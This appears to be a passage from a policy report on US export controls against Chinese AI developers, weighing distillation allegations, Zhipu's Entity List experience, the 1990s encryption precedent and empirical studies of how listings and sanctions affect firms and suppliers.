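The counts of exchanges, if they are right, are evidence of large-scale copying, but they do not show how much the copying contributed to the Chinese models. If each of the first 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the pieces of words that models process, the total would be 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. That would be far too little to build a model from nothing, but it could help a great deal in the later stage of training, when developers teach a finished model to reason or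 write code. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution makes this distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expects a crackdown on distillation to slow updates to existing models, and limits on rented computing power to have more effect on the big training runs behind new ones. If he is right, the agencies overstated the role of distillation when they called it the core.

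Congress had begun to respond in the spring. A House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would create a public list of "AI Model Extraction Attackers" and make those on it eligible for the Entity List and for financial sanctions, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 on 22 April, moving it towards a vote of the full House. The Straits Times reported in *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* that a separate House report called for the Commerce Department to consider listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In October two House members introduced a milder bill, which would have the government's standards agency work with companies on voluntary ways to detect distillation, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026).

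Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that Entity List designations would be "on the table". *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that BIS had listed no Chinese open-weight developer over distillation by mid-October. The November listings included an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, but they resulted from the Megaspeed investigation. Alibaba called its subsidiary's listing a mistake, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

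### Zhipu after its listing

Zhipu, a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University, shows what such a listing might achieve. BIS listed it and several subsidiaries in January 2025, saying that their AI research helped to modernise China's military. PolicyRisk's *U.S. Adds More Chinese Companies to Economic Naughty List* (2025) reports that the listing covered all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption that licence applications would be denied. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not do its business much harm.

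The country-wide control already kept Nvidia's best chips from Zhipu. The listing cut Zhipu off from weaker chips that other Chinese developers could still buy without a licence, such as the H20 in early 2025 and Nvidia's workstation cards in 2026. Zhipu also lost access to ordinary American equipment and commercial software.

Zhipu kept the chips it already owned and turned increasingly to Chinese ones. In January 2026 it released GLM-Image, an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend hardware. An image generator needs much less computing power than a leading language model, so this did not show that Ascend chips could train Zhipu's largest models. The company has continued to work with Huawei on systems for training them.

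Zhipu has released new models regularly since the listing. It published the weights of GLM-4.5 in July 2025 and of the much larger GLM-5 in February 2026, and later released GLM-5.4. It raised more than $500 million on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Its next model, GLM-5.5, was due in November but is late. A Reuters source quoted by VOA said the new American limits on renting chips abroad could delay it until early 2027 or later.

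If so, Zhipu was probably still relying on rented foreign computing power almost two years after BIS listed it, as BIS's old advice on renting seemed to allow. Moonshot is not on the list, but a person familiar with its operations said that losing all its computing power abroad could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. The two companies differ in many ways, but the country-wide limit on rented chips seems to threaten both, while it is hard to find any delay that the listing alone caused Zhipu.

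The listing did not keep Zhipu away from American models either, if the September advisory is correct. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises the advisory's charge that by mid-2026, about a year and a half after it was listed, the company had taken billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. American developers can refuse to serve a listed company only if they recognise that it is the customer.

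The listing also does not stop anyone from using Zhipu's models, because the Entity List restricts what people send to a company, not what they receive from it. An American programmer can lawfully download GLM-5 from a public website and run it at home, and the American chip company Cerebras has offered GLM models to its customers. An American who privately sent Zhipu improved code might need a licence, but publishing the same code generally would not require one. The government would need a different measure, such as the Treasury's SDN List, to stop Americans from dealing with Zhipu, and even then copies of the models would remain on computers around the world.

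### Encryption software in the 1990s

American officials had faced this problem before with encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. The State Department controlled most of it as a weapon until 1996, when the Commerce Department took over. Companies could generally export mass-market programs only with 40-bit keys, which were short enough for an intelligence agency to try every possibility. Netscape therefore made a 128-bit version of its web browser for Americans and a 40-bit version for export. In 1995 a French computer scientist broke the export version in eight days with about 120 workstations.

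Strong encryption left the United States despite export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case without charges. The Commerce Department's rules on electronic source code, the text of a program as people write it, did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters printed the source code of a later version. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

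Two lawsuits tested whether the government could require a licence to publish such code. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, won in a federal appeals court in California in May 1999. Two of the three judges held that such source code was protected speech and that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on it. The court withdrew that decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. In April 2000 another appeals court agreed, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, that the First Amendment protects source code. It did not strike down the controls, and left a lower court to consider the new rules.

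The new rules of January 2000 removed most of the restrictions. Companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. Anyone could publish encryption source code online after sending the Commerce Department a copy or the web address. The government had been under pressure from the lawsuits and from American software companies, which were losing sales to foreign competitors with equally strong products. The old limits did lasting damage, as researchers found in 2015 that many websites still accepted the weak export-grade keys and that an attacker could make a browser use them.

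The comparison with encryption software holds best for published weights. The government can't recall GLM-5, just as it couldn't recall PGP. A ban on American publication would do little to keep encryption software or model weights from foreigners, because other countries publish them too.

The free-speech rulings on encryption apply less clearly to model weights. The judges in Bernstein's case stressed that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, and declined to say that all software is speech. Hardly anyone can read billions of weights, so a court might treat them more like a machine than an essay. But researchers do publish weights so that others can study them, and a ban on publication would be much easier to challenge than a licence requirement for private sales.

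The comparison with encryption fails because leading AI models are much harder to make. In the 1990s, a good programmer could write strong encryption on a home computer from published mathematics, but matching a leading AI model takes thousands of chips, which a government can restrict. American AI companies also want to keep their best weights secret, whereas the software companies of the 1990s lobbied to sell strong encryption everywhere. A control on closed weights would therefore have had a better chance of working than the control on encryption did, but only while closed models stayed ahead of open ones. The best Chinese open-weight models are now some months behind the closed models.

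## What studies of many listed companies and sanctioned states have measured

Zhipu is one of more than a thousand listed companies and institutes in China, and its experience may not be typical. Economists have tried to measure the average effect of a listing by comparing many listed companies with unlisted ones. Political scientists have counted how often sanctions on states achieved their purpose.

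### Comparing listed companies with unlisted ones

Most studies of companies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a group of Chinese companies spent an average of 20 million yuan on research in the year before BIS listed them and 26 million in the year after. Listing may not have caused the whole rise of 6 million, because similar unlisted companies also increased their average spending over the same period, from 10 million to 14 million. Researchers using this method assume that the listed companies would also have added 4 million if BIS had not listed them, and attribute the remaining 2 million to the listing.

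That assumption is often doubtful, because BIS does not choose companies at random. It might list a chip designer that has just won a military contract and would have spent more on research anyway because of the contract. Researchers using this method would then wrongly attribute the increase to the listing. This problem, called selection bias, can also make a listing look more harmful than it was, for example if BIS lists companies that prosecutors are already investigating and customers are already leaving.

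The usual remedy is to match each listed company with similar unlisted ones. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), the listed companies had about five times the revenue of the average unlisted company in the same industries. The study compared them with about 2,100 unlisted companies, out of some 115,000, that were closer in size and profit. But matching relies on company records, so it cannot allow for the military ties or secret intelligence that led officials to pick one company over another of the same size.

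A listing can also affect the unlisted companies in the comparison. If a customer moves from a listed company to an unlisted rival, one group loses the sale and the other gains it, so the gap between them overstates the harm. If nervous American suppliers drop unlisted Chinese customers too, both groups are harmed and the gap understates it.

### Research spending and patents

Studies of research at listed Chinese companies have produced conflicting results. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that listing raised research intensity, which is research spending relative to company size. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found no rise in research spending. *Technological Decoupling* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025) found that listed companies applied for fewer and weaker patents.

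| Study | Companies and period | Compared with | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Publicly traded manufacturers, 2013–2022 | Manufacturers not on the list | Research intensity up 16.58% the next year, with little or no gain in output | Does not correct for how BIS chose the companies |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded manufacturers and IT companies, 2015–2022 | Unlisted companies with similar productivity, capital, ownership and subsidies | No significant change in research spending | Follows companies for only a year or so after listing |
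| Cao and colleagues | Companies that patent regularly, listed 2013–2019 | Companies in the same sector with similar patent records | Patents down 9.9%, or 14.0% after adjusting for quality | Patents miss research that companies keep secret |

Hayakawa and Yang explain part of the conflict by noting that a company's research intensity rises when its assets shrink. If a company with assets of 100 million yuan spends 5 million on research, its intensity is 5 percent. If its assets fall to 94 million and it spends the same amount, its intensity rises to 5.3 percent. They found that the assets of listed companies fell by about 6 percent, though this result disappeared when they used a different statistical method.

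A 6 percent fall in assets cannot fully explain the 16.58 percent rise in intensity that Hu and colleagues found, because it raises intensity by only about 6 percent. In one of their tests, they also found a rise in research spending itself. Hayakawa and Yang suspect selection bias, because BIS was more likely to list companies that were already more productive and better subsidised. That is plausible, but Hayakawa and Yang found no significant increase even before they corrected for this bias.

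Another possible reason is that Hayakawa and Yang treated every publicly traded company in a listed group as if BIS had listed it, although most unnamed subsidiaries could still buy ordinary American goods. If the listing barely affected many companies in the sample, including them would have pulled the average effect towards zero. "No significant change" also means only that chance could easily explain the difference, so the study could have missed a moderate rise in research spending.

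Chinese subsidies may have hidden some of the damage. Hayakawa and Yang found that listed companies received about 23 percent more government money in the year of their listing than similar unlisted companies. The increase was clear for companies facing a presumption of denial. Companies whose suppliers could get case-by-case review built up their inventories instead, perhaps because they feared stricter treatment later. Either response can help a company continue its research, but subsidies shift part of the cost to the Chinese government.

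The fall in patents seems to have come more from lost collaboration with American inventors than from lost access to parts. Cao and colleagues found it mainly among companies that had previously worked with American inventors, and these companies collaborated less with Americans after BIS listed them. Patents did not fall significantly among active patenters with no earlier American partners. They also fell less at companies with the strongest patent records in their industries. However, the China Initiative, a US Justice Department campaign against Chinese economic espionage, ran at about the same time and frightened many researchers away from joint work with China. Cao and colleagues allowed for changes that affected a whole sector, but the campaign may have discouraged work with the listed companies in particular.

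A listed company could spend more and still patent less, because engineers who spend a year redesigning a product around Chinese parts cost money but may invent nothing worth patenting. A patent application can also come years after the research began, and the patent data used by Cao and colleagues end in 2021, only two years after the last listings they studied. A company could patent less while it looks for new partners and more once it has found them. Hayakawa and Yang also describe two studies from 2024, by Anwar and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues, in which listed companies increased their research intensity or their patents. Those studies cover longer periods, starting in 1997 and 2007 respectively, and include years when BIS listed few Chinese companies.

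### A rule on goods instead of companies

A 2007 rule provides a better comparison group, although it named no companies. It required a licence to export certain dual-use goods if the exporter knew that they were for military use in China. A draft covered 77 categories of goods, but officials dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported goods from any of the remaining 59 categories with companies that had imported goods only from the dropped ones. Both groups had bought goods that officials considered restricting, so they were probably more alike than listed and unlisted companies usually are.

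Between 2007 and 2013, companies that lost access to the restricted goods increased their research spending by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent, relative to the comparison group. They had good reason to innovate, because they could not fully replace what they had lost. Their imports of the restricted goods fell by 89.5 percent from the United States and by 55.4 percent from all countries combined.

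Chinese companies that made substitutes for the restricted goods also responded, more than quadrupling their patents on related technology from only about one a year for every 50 companies. Liu and colleagues had to identify these suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, seven years after the rule, so some may have become suppliers because of it.

The comparison is good but not perfect, because officials kept the goods with the greatest military value on the list, and the companies that bought them may already have been more ambitious. When Liu and colleagues matched the companies more closely, the rise in patents remained but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant.

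The contrast with Cao and colleagues' results may arise because the 2007 rule restricted less than a listing does. Importers under the rule lost access to some American goods but could still buy others and work with American engineers. A listing usually restricts everything subject to the EAR and discourages American partners from working with the company. If this explains the contrast, restricting a few goods could prompt more innovation than cutting off a whole company. But the companies and periods also differ, and China's research spending was growing very fast in the years after 2007.

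### Sales, jobs and survival

The largest estimates of harm come from Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Using company accounts from 2012 to 2024, they found that listing reduced revenue by an average of 58 percent, assets by 36 percent and employment by 33 percent. The losses grew over time, with revenue down 35 percent in the first year and 82 percent after five years. The five-year figure comes only from companies that BIS listed before 2020.

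Profits and solvency, a company's ability to cover its debts, did not change significantly. Albertson and colleagues conclude that listing shrinks companies but does not usually put them out of business. Their sample could hardly have shown widespread failures, however, because it includes only companies with at least three years of accounts after their listing, which excludes any that failed sooner. Of 1,227 listed Chinese companies, 660 had some usable financial data and only 149 had enough to be included.

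A 58 percent fall is surprisingly large for a measure that restricts only what a company can buy. Huawei's revenue fell 28.5 percent in its worst year, under controls much stricter than most. The companies in this sample were far smaller, averaging about 640 employees, and may have had fewer ways to replace American parts. Hayakawa and Yang found no significant fall in income among publicly traded companies, which tend to be large. The average effect therefore seems to depend heavily on which companies have usable accounts.

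Albertson and colleagues suggest that a listed company's sales might fall because its products get worse without American parts, because it cannot make enough of them, or because customers avoid a supplier that looks risky. The reason matters for policy, because frightened customers may come back once the company finds other suppliers, while a company that cannot make its product has a more lasting problem. The companies' accounts do not show which reason applies, but they do show that revenue fell faster than employment, which means many companies kept workers they had less work for.

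### What American suppliers lost

A listing also tends to lower the share prices of the target's suppliers. In *Securing Technological Leadership*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied 156 American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS put on one of its lists between 2010 and 2022. Over the 20 trading days after the announcement, the suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5 percent relative to what each share's usual relationship to the market would predict. An earlier study by Allen (2021) found a similar fall of 2.2 percent among suppliers of Chinese technology companies, according to Bai and Li in *Navigating Targeted Sanctions*.

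The 2.5 percent fall amounts to $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all suppliers combined. These are the losses investors expected over many years, so they are not comparable with Balbontin's estimate of lost sales to Huawei.

The suppliers' accounts show that investors were right to worry. Crosignani and colleagues compared the suppliers with other American exporters to China that were similar in size and in the same industry. In the three years after a listing, the suppliers' revenue was 8.6 percent lower and their employment 6.6 percent lower than expected from this comparison. Investment did not change significantly.

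Suppliers also pulled back from Chinese companies that BIS had not listed. They ended 50 to 75 percent more of their relationships with these companies than similar exporters did, and started 60 to 68 percent fewer with Chinese customers. They may have feared that the goods would end up with a listed company, or that BIS would list their other customers next. Within three years they had not made up for the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries.

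The listed Chinese companies adjusted more easily. They replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, and their number of suppliers hardly changed. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, an early draft by Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), found that the shares of the listed companies' Chinese suppliers rose when BIS announced a listing. Neither result shows whether the Chinese parts were as good as the American ones.

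The New York Fed study covers the Unverified List and the Military End-User List as well as the Entity List. Leaving out the Unverified List, which is much less strict, made little difference to the share-price results. The revenue and jobs estimates may be too high for a typical supplier because the main sample excludes 17 cases in which the first listing seemed less important. When BIS had listed several companies from the same Chinese group, Crosignani and colleagues kept the supplier in that sample only if its shares had fallen most at the first listing. They report similar but less precise results with the 17 cases included.

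Bai and Li found much smaller costs when they studied the profits of Huawei's suppliers. They compared 39 American suppliers with 506 competitors that had never supplied Huawei, using data from 2015 to 2023. On average, the suppliers' return on assets (operating profit as a share of assets) hardly differed from what the comparison would predict.

The average combines three groups. Fifteen companies kept supplying Huawei, 14 stopped, and ten first supplied it in 2020 or later, after it was listed. The new suppliers' return on assets rose by about 4.5 percentage points relative to competitors, while Bai and Li found no significant change in the other two groups. The companies that stopped tended to have more customers elsewhere in the electronics industry, so they could do without Huawei's business.

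Selection affects this result too, because a company that starts supplying a listed customer presumably expects to make good money from it. Its profits therefore do not show what a typical American company would gain. Only ten companies started, and they did so during a worldwide shortage of chips. The absence of a significant loss among the companies that stopped is also weak evidence that stopping did them no harm. The estimate could rule out only losses larger than about 3.2 percentage points, which is about half the sample's average return on assets of around 6 percent.

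### How often sanctions on states succeed

Researchers who study sanctions on states have fewer cases and usually have to judge each one from its history. The best-known collection is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues, whose third edition (2007) covers 204 cases since the First World War. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. A case counted as a success if the product of the two scores was at least 9. By that standard, 70 cases (34 percent) succeeded.

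| Aim of the sanctions | Cases | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modest change of policy | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| A change of regime or a move to democracy | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| Stopping a military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Weakening the target's military | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Another major change of policy | 33 | 10 | 30% |

Weakening the target's military is the aim closest to that of most export controls. But the 29 cases include the blockades of the two world wars, when fighting also weakened the target, so the 31 percent rate is a poor guide to peacetime controls. The collection also scores whole packages of sanctions, so in most cases it cannot separate the effect of an export ban from that of an aid cut or a freeze on bank accounts.

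The political scientist Robert Pape reexamined an earlier edition, which had 115 cases and 40 claimed successes. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he accepted only five of the 40. He attributed 18 to the use of force, found no real concession by the target in eight, treated six as ordinary trade disputes, and thought three too unclear to count. His success rate was therefore under 5 percent. Pape tested whether sanctions can replace military force, which is a stricter standard than whether they help. Much of the gap between 34 and 5 percent comes from that stricter standard. It is reasonable to prefer the looser one for export controls, because governments rarely use them alone.

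Both counts may understate the power of sanctions because they leave out many cases in which a threat was enough. A government that expects sanctions to hurt it badly has good reason to give way before they begin. As the political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in 2003, imposed sanctions therefore tend to fall on targets that have already decided to bear them.

Nicholas Miller applied this idea to nuclear weapons in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). From the 1970s, American law threatened to cut off aid to countries that sought the bomb. Miller argued that this threat deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting a weapons programme. Those that went ahead mostly had less to lose, so sanctions on them usually failed. On this view, Pakistan's bomb is weak evidence against the policy, because the countries it deterred never appear in a list of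 sanctions cases. But alliances and the Non-Proliferation Treaty discouraged many of the same countries, so it is hard to tell how much the threat of sanctions added.

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of scholars, judged the success of United Nations sanctions separately for each purpose. Its main findings appear in *Targeted Sanctions* (2016), edited by Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho. The group divided UN sanctions since 1991 into 63 episodes, starting a new one when the sanctions or their aims changed significantly. Sanctions succeeded in coercing the target in about 10 percent of episodes. They succeeded in constraining it, which covers both denial and delay, in a little over a quarter, and in signalling about as often.

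The consortium counted signalling as a success only if the signal had affected the target or strengthened an international norm. Its figures should not be treated as success rates for export controls, because many of the episodes concerned civil wars or terrorism, and the UN often combined sanctions with peacekeepers or negotiations. Like Hufbauer and colleagues, scholars also had to estimate how much the sanctions contributed.

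### When the weapon or the model arrives

None of these studies measures whether the controls delayed a weapon or an AI system. A supplier of missile parts may lose half its revenue and still deliver the parts on time if the government protects its military work and lets the civilian business shrink. The studies of Russia's trade measured which goods arrived, and the 1999 estimates for India and Pakistan measured lost national income. Patents may be a particularly poor guide to weapons because military laboratories keep much of their work secret.

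For AI, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) proposes a faster measure. It counts how often developers make their own copies of projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code, in the weeks around four American policy events, including the chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023. The counts could show a change in what developers are working on, but not whether a Chinese laboratory finished a model six months late. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 controls, which would make it hard to attribute a later surge in AI projects to the controls.

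Difference-in-differences needs many similar cases, so it is poorly suited to measuring delays to something a country does only once, such as developing its first long-range missile. The closest thing to a measured delay in the cases so far is the roughly three years between September 2020, when TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, and August 2023, when Huawei launched a phone with a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC. This interval covers a single company with a known starting point. A better test would use forecasts that officials recorded before imposing a control, giving separate dates for the target's progress with and without it. Intelligence agencies make such forecasts for weapons programmes but keep most of them secret.
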